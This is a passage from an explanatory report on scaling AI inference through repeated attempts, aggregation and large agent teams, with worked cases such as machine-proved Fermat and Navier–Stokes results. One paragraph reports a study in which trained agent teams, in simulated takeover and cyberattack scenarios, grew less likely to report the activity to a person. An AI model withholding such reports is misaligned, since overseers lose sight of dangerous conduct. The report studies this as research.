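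Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For many of them, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's first-attempt success rate, so no number of attempts could have let them catch up.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts an operator should allow if a working program earns one point and a faulty one that passes the tests loses points. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. At high enough penalties, it was best to make no attempts. Programs for easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so one that passes only after many is usually for a hard task and is more likely to be faulty.

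The limit of five attempts depends on an illustrative penalty, and on short tasks and models from 2024. When the penalty was low, some of the models did best with far more attempts. The cap on accuracy holds regardless of these choices, because it follows mathematically for any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Later work supports the pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck maths answers that had passed an automatic check. False passes were more common on problems where the model had needed many attempts to get its first pass. Model judges doing the same recheck undercounted the false passes. However, Iyengar repeated the comparison of weak and strong models on three sets of programming tasks and found that more capable models write fewer wrong programs, but that their wrong programs are more likely to pass.

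A flawed verifier does much less damage when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that with *N* attempts and a false acceptance rate of *f*, the loss from false passes is at most *N* × *f*. With three attempts and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers, the loss is at most three percentage points.

Verifiers also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming contest problems, a solution listed as correct failed the tests. These mistakes mostly waste attempts, since another right answer may still pass.

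### Combining attempts

A model can read several attempts and write a new answer instead of choosing one of them. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that does this in rounds. The model gets the question with a group of candidate solutions and writes an improved one. The improved solutions become the candidates for the next round, and they can keep useful steps from attempts whose final answers were wrong.

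It is hard to tell whether the model combines the candidate solutions, because it may solve the problem again and do better by chance. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tests for this by having the model answer the question again without the candidates, under the same length limit. Even a clear difference in accuracy with and without the candidates doesn't show how often the model joins parts of different solutions.

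Long agent runs are harder to combine because each can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens, and eight of them won't fit into one context. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) used another agent to combine them. This agent can fetch the final answers, search a run for a keyword and read a chosen part of it. It typically compares the answers first, then looks up the evidence where they disagree. The table gives the average scores on six sets of web search and research tasks when GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion weights, did both the eight runs and the combining.

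| How the final answer is produced | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single run | 30.0 |
| Majority vote, where the task allows one | 32.8 |
| The run that reports the highest confidence | 39.0 |
| A new answer written from summaries of the runs | 41.2 |
| A new answer written from the eight final answers | 42.6 |
| A new answer from an agent that can search the runs | 47.9 |

The searching agent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 41% for writing summaries. On one demanding set of web searches, a single run found the answer 27% of the time, at least one of eight runs found it 59% of the time, and the agent returned it 56% of the time. The agent probably didn't solve these questions afresh, because it had no access to the web. But the runs contain the pages that each copy found, so the agent can check a claim against its source. The agent fell further short on difficult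 exam questions, where at least one run was right 51% of the time and the agent was right 37% of the time.

Combining attempts can even score higher than coverage, because the new answer may be right when none of the originals was. This happened on one set of searches when Lee and colleagues used a stronger model to combine a weaker model's runs.

### Results that have a score

Results on many tasks vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. If the goal is a faster program, for example, the operator can time every version and keep the fastest. Best-of-*n* usually means this kind of selection, where the highest-scoring of *n* attempts is kept. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

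Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured this on 12 long tasks, including speeding up chip programs, writing formal proofs and attacking a browser. On each task, about 100 agents running the same 27-billion-weight model worked separately for 12 hours, with a program that could score their work at any time. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 did, and 50 agents achieved 81% to 100%. (Putting the same 100 agents into ten teams that shared notes, and keeping the best team's result, did better on 10 of the 12 tasks.)

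The spread of the scores matters as much as the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. Its scores were high but varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little.

### More attempts or longer ones

An operator with a fixed budget can also make fewer, longer attempts. Gloeckle and colleagues compared the two options on their proof-checked programs. An agent wrote code and a proof, received Lean's error messages and tried again, with each turn taking one call to the model. For a given number of calls, attempts of 6 to 16 turns usually worked best, so a budget of 96 calls would allow 6 to 16 attempts. Their highest scores came from a larger budget of 16 attempts with up to 32 turns each, which let Claude 4.5 Opus solve 74% of one set of tasks and 62% of another.

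The budget at which starting over becomes worthwhile depends on how the system works. For GPT-5 working as a single agent, two attempts beat one longer attempt once the budget passed 22 calls. When a system divided each proof among several agents, one longer attempt did better until the budget reached about 1,200 calls.

Making an attempt longer often helps only up to a point. On one task that Wang and colleagues studied, the average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12, so two 6-hour agents were a better use of the money than one 12-hour agent. Li and colleagues made agents keep working up to set context lengths and found that accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Some agents no longer gave right answers that they had reached in shorter runs.

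The UK AI Security Institute compared the two approaches on newer and stronger models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Using runs by six models, it worked out how well they would have done if the same total number of tokens had been split among more or fewer attempts. Splitting helped most on medical questions and expert exam questions, which the models answered without tools. It helped least on software tasks and research-level maths, where the models ran code in an environment that kept their earlier work. A likely reason is that an agent has to use some of its tokens to learn its way around a project, and has to do so again in every new attempt.

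### Which tasks reward repeated attempts

Trying many times is best suited to formal proofs and programs with a measurable speed, because a machine can easily check each result, a failed attempt does no harm, and one success is enough. Even for these tasks, hundreds of attempts are useless if the model has no real chance of success. They make sense when each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, but are wasteful at 90%, where two attempts already give a 99% chance of at least one success.

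Software with ordinary tests calls for more caution. A few attempts usually help, but a program that passes only on the two-hundredth try needs closer review before anyone relies on it, particularly if a hidden bug would do a lot of damage. For questions with short answers and no checker, a vote among a few dozen attempts gives most of the benefit of voting. Research reports can improve with a handful of runs if another agent can examine the evidence behind them.

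Repeated attempts help little when an attempt can't be undone. An agent can draft a letter to a customer fifty times, but it can't send fifty letters and keep the one that got the best reply. To choose a draft by the reply it would get, the agent would need a good simulation of the customer, which would also be an imperfect verifier.

For tasks between these extremes, a small trial is a better guide than a general rule. Iyengar's method first makes several attempts, typically 8 to 64, at each of a set of problems with known answers. It then uses the results to decide how to divide a budget between attempts and checking. On new problems, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

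## How do many copies divide one problem?

Repeated attempts help only if one copy can do the whole job, and some jobs are too big for one copy. In August 2026, AI agents finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. No copy could have held more than a tiny part of the proof in its context. On a job of that size, each copy has to do a different part, and the parts have to fit together.

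Teams of copies usually work in a cycle. They split the task, assign the parts, work on them in separate contexts, share what they find, check and merge the results, and revise the plan based on what they learned.

A web research tool that Anthropic released in 2025 can divide a question, research the parts and combine the findings in minutes. According to *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts several helpers, typically three to five, which search at the same time and report back. It combines their findings and decides whether to start more helpers. Another agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the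 S&P 500, the system found them, while a single agent searching step by step did not.

On Anthropic's own test of research questions, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. But teams like this use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. Some of the gain probably came from using more tokens, since the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in scores on a separate test of web searching.

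### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. A proof in Lean has to be far longer because mathematicians skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier results. People had written only a tiny fraction of those results in Lean.

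Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents completed the Lean proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set up the project, occasionally told the agents which theorems to finish soon. People wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

Earlier attempts had failed. The agents made a good start but quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University. Separate contexts make these problems likely, because an agent that doesn't know what the others have proved may prove it again, or plan around a statement that another agent has since replaced. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved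 it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia had designed. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code, came from the failed attempts.

### Splitting the problem

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works poorly to put a large proof in a set of files and let agents fill in the gaps. When one agent changes a lemma, the computer has to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same file interfere with each other.

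Prove2Me avoids both problems by storing the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. An agent can submit a proof that relies on statements nobody has proved yet. Lean confirms that the theorem follows from those statements, and each unproved statement becomes a new task. Nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform, so a later proof of it will still fit the proofs that rely on it.

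One theorem on the platform concerns the corners of a cube in *n* dimensions. If you choose more than half of the corners, at least one of them is joined by edges to √*n* or more of the others you chose. A proof there derives this from four smaller results, mostly about matrices. An agent can prove one of the matrix results without knowing anything about cubes. Once all four have proofs, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

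For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents split statements in this way until they had a network of about 30,000. Any agent could ask the platform which unproved statements were ready to work on, so none had to keep track of the whole project.

Programming work isn't always easy to divide among agents. In early 2026, Carlini assigned 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a computer can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different test. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

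Carlini, rather than the agents, found a way to divide this job too. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay somewhere in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time, though they still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

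### Assigning the parts

A team can have a lead that hands out the work, or its members can choose tasks for themselves. Carlini's agents had no lead, and each claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that tracked changes to the project, forced the later one to pick something else.

When Anthropic repeated the Fermat project on a larger scale, it used one lead agent and 999 helpers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents' instructions contained little about organisation. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about anything unclear. During the run, a program sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time was left, each encouraging it to keep going.

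Vague instructions from the lead waste effort. In early versions of Anthropic's research tool, the lead might write only "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a helper looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then had the lead give each helper a goal, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Early leads also started as many as 50 helpers for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt that call for one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

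A lead can also hold up the work. In the research tool, it waited for every helper in a batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole team, and the lead couldn't redirect the other helpers while it waited. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also offers teams whose members share a task list and message each other directly. These teams use many more tokens than one agent, and Anthropic advises against them when steps must be done in order or agents would edit the same file.

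### Working apart and sharing findings

In the 1,000-agent run, each agent worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, with no internet access. This was a safeguard, but it also kept the agents from overloading a shared machine. When Anthropic had put 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs used up its memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them.

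Each agent had its own branch, a separate version of the project's files, so its half-finished changes couldn't break the others' work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Anthropic chose a standard type of database partly because it can handle a thousand agents writing to it at once. If two agents try to claim the same lemma, the database can accept one claim and reject the other. An agent can also look up only the entries it needs, which keeps the rest out of its context.

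Agents can share warnings as well as results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the August run, reports that on the third day one agent pointed out a false claim in another's proof plan. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped that approach. Chen and colleagues likewise gave Prove2Me a discussion channel where agents post their progress and lessons.

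Copies that work apart still repeat a lot of each other's work. After the August run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished proof. Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files matched a statement in another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The repetition makes the proof longer and harder to maintain, though it doesn't make it wrong. Carlini dealt with the same problem in the compiler by giving one agent the job of finding and combining duplicate code.

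### Checking and merging

Merging is easiest when a machine can check each part. In the 1,000-agent run, an agent that finished a proof asked to merge it into the project's main version, where a program graded it. In the August run, Lean checked each proof against the statements it relied on.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't stop agents from spending days trying to prove a false one while everything that depends on it stays unproved. In August, other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one of these reviewers approved a false lemma. Another agent computed a case that the reviewer had only argued about, and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

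A statement can also be true but mean something other than what its author intended. To catch this on Prove2Me, an agent that hasn't seen the source translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. People make this comparison only for the main theorem, its definitions and the most important steps towards it. Agents can add other lemmas freely, because a bad lemma can't make Lean accept an invalid proof of the main theorem.

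The last open statement of the August run was proved at 10 pm on the eleventh day. Within seconds, that completed the proofs of everything that depended on it, including Fermat's Last Theorem. But Prove2Me had checked the proofs one at a time, so Anthropic still had to check that they worked together. The next morning, its team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. Two independent checking programs also accepted the result.

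Ordinary software has no check as complete as this. Carlini's agents often had to merge conflicting changes and generally managed to, but late in the project their new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests of each change. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Those tests covered correctness better than quality. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with its optimisations off.

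Merging can become the slowest step. Chen and colleagues describe large Lean projects in which every change has to go through one queue, because any change may force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Adding agents to such a project mostly makes the queue longer.

### Changing the plan

During the August run, the agents repeatedly revised their estimates of how long each part would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major theorem would take one to three weeks. By mid-afternoon, they had cut this to a few days to a week, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because a proof from a few days earlier already contained the hardest part.

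Other estimates were too low. One agent expected a lemma to take a few days, but another noticed that the proof depended on a theorem the project had rated at months of work. The second agent then found a shortcut that covered only the special case of the lemma needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Errors this large could send many agents to the wrong tasks if nobody corrected the plan.

### Why the two Fermat runs don't measure the effect of team size

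Anthropic published the August proof in September 2026 and the 1,000-agent run in November.

| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About one-seventh as long |
| Model | Internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
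| Coordination | Prove2Me | Shared database and Git |
| Direction from a researcher | Occasional | None |
| Targets and lemmas supplied | The final theorem | 60 statements to prove, with definitions, and 47 lemmas already proved in August |

The larger team finished about nine times sooner, but we can't credit this to its size, because the model, the tools and the starting material had also changed. The 60 statements were the final theorem and 59 milestones toward it. The August team had to find its own milestones, and the 47 lemmas were work that the larger team didn't have to do.

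The 1,000-agent run was faster partly because it needed a third as many tokens as the August run. That alone would have made it three times as fast at the same total rate of writing. The other factor of about three came from a higher total rate. That increase is modest for a team at least ten times as large, possibly because many helpers spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for new work.

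Another comparison that seems to favour small teams has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me turned a textbook into 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days. An earlier project elsewhere used about 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook in seven days. The six agents had both newer models and a different platform, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

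### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a fluid can do this when a smooth outside force acts on it.

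OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the agents worked. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

OpenAI combined division of labour with repeated attempts. Some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. OpenAI encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. Later, it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that succeeded had received such guidance.

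People made some of the most important changes to the plan. After nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours solving a similar problem about fluids with no viscosity, or internal friction, OpenAI's researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the solution to the similar one. During the work, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

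The Navier–Stokes effort took about 130 billion output tokens, around 65 times as many as the 1,000-agent Fermat run, and OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have done a lot of work between messages. In its announcement, OpenAI did not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the proof, whether some of them led others, or how many contributed to the final argument, so it is hard to judge whether 1,000 agents could have done the same.

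The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reported his allegation that OpenAI turned its attention to outside forces after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies having seen any of that work before he and Alpöge released it.

### From written instructions to training

People wrote most of the rules these teams followed, such as how an agent claims a task or how many helpers to assign to a question. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would soon replace many of these rules with training. Users of earlier models often added "let's think step by step" to their prompts, until better training made this unnecessary. Epoch AI expected the same to happen with teamwork, with models learning how many copies to start, how to divide a task and what to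 do when copies get in each other's way. An agent in the middle of a task also knows things that nobody could have put in a prompt beforehand. The 1,000-agent Fermat run fits this prediction, since its instructions were short and the agents had to work out most of their organisation themselves.

If nine agents together produce a good report, the developer has to decide which agents' behaviour the training should strengthen. The developers of Kimi K2.5, the forerunner of Kimi K2.6, avoided this problem by training only the lead and leaving the helpers' weights unchanged. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained all the agents together and gave each the same credit for the team's result. This also rewards useless members of successful teams, but useful behaviour should be more common in those teams, so the training can still strengthen it over many runs.

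Zarov and colleagues' model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion weights, and every member of a team is a copy with the same weights. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, give each a role and tools, and fire them. The agents share files and a message board, where each can choose to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all. They trained these teams on 147 kinds of task with a time limit, which made it worthwhile to work in parallel.

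The teams organised themselves differently as training went on. In software projects, lead roles rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. The share of opening plans that gave agents different components to build fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate stages for building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%.

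After training, Avalon-M1-Mini did better in a team with up to eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though not on the coding ones. Much of the gain came from using more tokens. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of team, each model's scores fell on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, started from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, so the difference in training is the most likely reason that only Avalon-M1-Mini benefited from teamwork.

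Zarov and colleagues also tested the agents in simulated situations where they could help with a takeover or a cyberattack, or sign a doctored safety report. The agents almost always refused throughout training, but in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios they became less likely to report what was happening to a person. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the team, but they haven't tested this explanation.

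## When do extra copies stop helping?

Extra copies can finish a job sooner, get through more jobs, or solve a problem that one copy can't. An operator with many separate jobs can finish more of them with each added copy, until it runs out of chips or jobs. Adding copies to speed up a single job stops helping earlier, because some steps have to wait for others. It is much less clear whether a team can solve harder problems than one copy on the same budget, and researchers who have tested this disagree.

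### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law, the formula that Sotala quotes, dates from 1967, and *Amdahl's law for AI agents* applies it to agents. If a share *s* of a job is serial, the speed-up from *n* copies is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are serial work that can't be split among copies. Ten copies would do the job about 7 times as fast, a hundred about 17 times, and a thousand about 20 times. A thousand copies could do the other 95 hours of work in about six minutes, but they would still need the 5 serial hours, so no number of copies could make the job more than 20 times as fast.

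Few jobs consist of one serial block and one parallel block. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after agents finish the steps it depends on. Suppose a task has 100 steps of an hour each, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 20. One copy needs 100 hours and any number of copies needs at least 20, so the greatest possible speed-up is fivefold. The number of copies that can work at once also changes during a task. A software project might have work for one copy while the design is being settled and for dozens a few hours later.

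Both calculations assume that dividing the work creates no extra work.

### The cost of coordination

Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Fred Brooks, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and a bigger team has more people to keep informed. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so ten workers have 45 links, a hundred have 4,950 and a thousand have 499,500.

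Copies started from a saved state need no such training, but they still have to read each other's messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) estimates that an *m*-token message uses about 2*m* tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If each of 1,000 agents sent a 500-token message to every other agent, the messages would use about a billion tokens in total. Each agent would have to read about 500,000 of them, more than twice what fitted into the context of Anthropic's research tool.

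If every agent reports to a lead instead, the number of links falls from 499,500 to 999, but the lead has to read all the reports. A lead that can take in *W* tokens can read at most *W*/*m* messages of *m* tokens each, which is 400 if *W* is 200,000 and *m* is 500. A larger team needs a layer of agents to summarise the reports, and the lead never sees the details they leave out. Most agents don't need to talk to most others, though. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents could have formed nearly 50 million pairs, but they sent only 2.7 million messages.

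Some experiments have found a best team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though teams of that size may not finish first or build the best applications. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test of groups of 4 to 128 agents on an artificial task, in which performance peaked at 16 agents and then fell.

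Thomson Reuters describes a game that shows how a large group can fail. Each agent sees a sliver of a flag, and the group has to agree on the country. A small group may not see the detail that distinguishes the French flag from the Dutch or Russian one. Sixteen agents saw enough to recognise France, but 64 split between France and Peru, and neither side gave way. One explanation is that members of a small group talk to everybody, including those who disagree.

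Better organisation can reduce this overhead. The coding company Cursor had older and newer versions of its agent teams build the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that the better-coordinated teams achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected that people would have to design agent teams as carefully as companies, but now thinks AI systems have learned to organise the work themselves. The best team size measured today may therefore be too small for next year's models.

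### One agent or a team on whole programs

Programming is a demanding test for teams, because agents can write the parts of a program separately but the parts have to work together. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs with and without helpers in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. In NL2Repo, the agent gets a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it gets documentation and a working version of the program it has to rebuild, which it can run to compare results. Both benchmarks hide the scoring tests, so the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished.

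In one setup, a single agent worked alone in Codex. In the other, an extra sentence in the prompt allowed the agent to use up to 20 helpers at a time. The agent decided how many to start and how to divide the work. Agents allowed to use helpers always did, typically starting 7 to 10. The table gives the average share of hidden tests the finished programs passed.

| Model and benchmark | One agent | With helpers | Cost compared with one agent |
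|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Helpers raised scores by about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but helpers raised the score in all four comparisons. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, on which the lone agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. In a smaller test on ten ProgramBench tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.7% alone and 95.5% with helpers, at 3.1 times the cost.

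For the same money, a single agent did as well as a team or better. After each had spent $3 on an NL2Repo task, the single agent was passing 67% of the tests on average and the team 32%. Lyu and colleagues also tried teams whose helpers ran a cheaper, weaker model, but these scored below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

Whether helpers saved time depended on how the parts fitted together. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team took 19 minutes on NL2Repo and the single agent took 27. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so after five minutes the team was passing 47% of them and the single agent 17%. On ProgramBench, the team and the single agent both took about 40 minutes. Its tests run the whole program, and none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The lead of a team wrote that file later than a single agent did.

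Helpers may add less as single agents improve, but the evidence is mixed. Helpers added more on hard ProgramBench tasks, and Lyu and colleagues ran a further comparison on 16 of these. The average gain was 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. They link this decline to better single agents, since GPT-6.1 Sol works much longer before stopping. However, the median gain on the 16 tasks rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points before falling to 3.1, and on the ten hard tasks in the random sample it rose throughout, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4. With only one to three runs per setup on each task, luck could explain much of the difference.

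### Why helpers raised scores on hard tasks

Part of the gain came from extra checking. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked on a hard task, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent, which was rebuilding a database tool, stopped even though its tests had never connected to a database.

Teams ran more checks, but one extra sentence also made a single agent more thorough by telling it to try every part of the original program before writing any code. On a tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests without the sentence and 75% with it, while a team passed 77%. Across all the hard tasks, the sentence added an average of 6.7 points and raised the cost by 50%, while using a team added 8.8 points and raised the cost by 275%. The sentence's median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks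 account for much of its average benefit, and it did little for the two newer models.

Fresh context also helped. Lyu and colleagues made agents keep working on three hard tasks until a time budget ran out, which was up to 20 hours for a single agent. After 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, they had two agents continue from the same code. One kept its conversation, while the other started with an empty context and cleared it every three hours. The agent with the empty context progressed faster over the first hour in all six comparisons but finished clearly ahead in only one.

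In that one case, the agent that kept its conversation spent the first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed exactly the same tests. A helper also starts with an empty context, which may be one reason teams do well on long jobs. When Lyu and colleagues started a new team from the same code, it improved the program sooner than the restarted single agent did, but not by more for the same money.

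The last factor Lyu and colleagues identified is modularity, meaning how well the code is divided into separate parts. On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while a team spread its code across 22 files. Delta was the only one of the three tasks on which the team clearly beat the single agent at equal cost with both models tested. They ran each setup only once on delta and treat the result as a case study.

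Dividing the code also caused failures. In one case, the team was rebuilding a compiler whose input programs often begin with lines that import other files. The lead added an error check that wrongly rejected all of these lines, then ran 27 tests. The tests all used one-line programs, so none revealed the mistake.

In another case, the lead wrote the core of an interpreter for the language Lua and assigned nine standard libraries to helpers. The finished program failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. In 69 of them, a library needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had provided it.

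### Comparisons on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team on a wider range of work, including web browsing, office tasks and programming. One kind of team had a lead, another had members who talked directly to each other, and a third had both. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program collected their answers. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, team and task. Each system had about the same amount of compute, so a team had to share it among its members.

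A team of agents with a lead scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower on a planning game. Agents can split a question about a company's finances into separate questions about its sales, costs and debts. In a planning game, each move depends on the one before, so a team has to use tokens to pass along the state of the game and has fewer left to work out the next move.

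Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent was right more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues think the overhead of coordination then outweighs the little improvement still available. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in performance. Lyu and colleagues found that teams with helpers did better than single agents that already passed 68% to 80% of the tests, though those teams had several times the budget.

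The budgets in Kim and colleagues' experiment matched only on average. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that single agents took about 7 turns and teams with a lead about 28, and that Kim and colleagues describe no limit on what an individual run could use. If teams did use more than their share, they would look worse in a test that held every run to the same budget.

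In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the systems had equal budgets of reasoning tokens. The questions required the model to connect several facts, and single agents matched or beat teams in all three families of models. One reason may be that agents lose information when they pass it on. Suppose a lead turns a document *X* into a summary *Y*, and a helper uses only the summary to write an answer *Z*. A standard result called the data processing inequality states that

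*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer can't contain more information about the document than the summary does. An agent that reads the whole document avoids this loss. But the inequality concerns what information is available, and a model may not use all of it well. Lyu and colleagues' agents worked faster after losing their whole conversation.

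Debate, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own, has also done poorly when budgets are equal. *PACE* (2026) summarises a comparison of 23 models over 5,500 runs, in which debate often did no better than a simple vote among separate attempts. In another set of comparisons, voting did at least as well as debate 93% of the time.

### Do large teams add intelligence or only speed?

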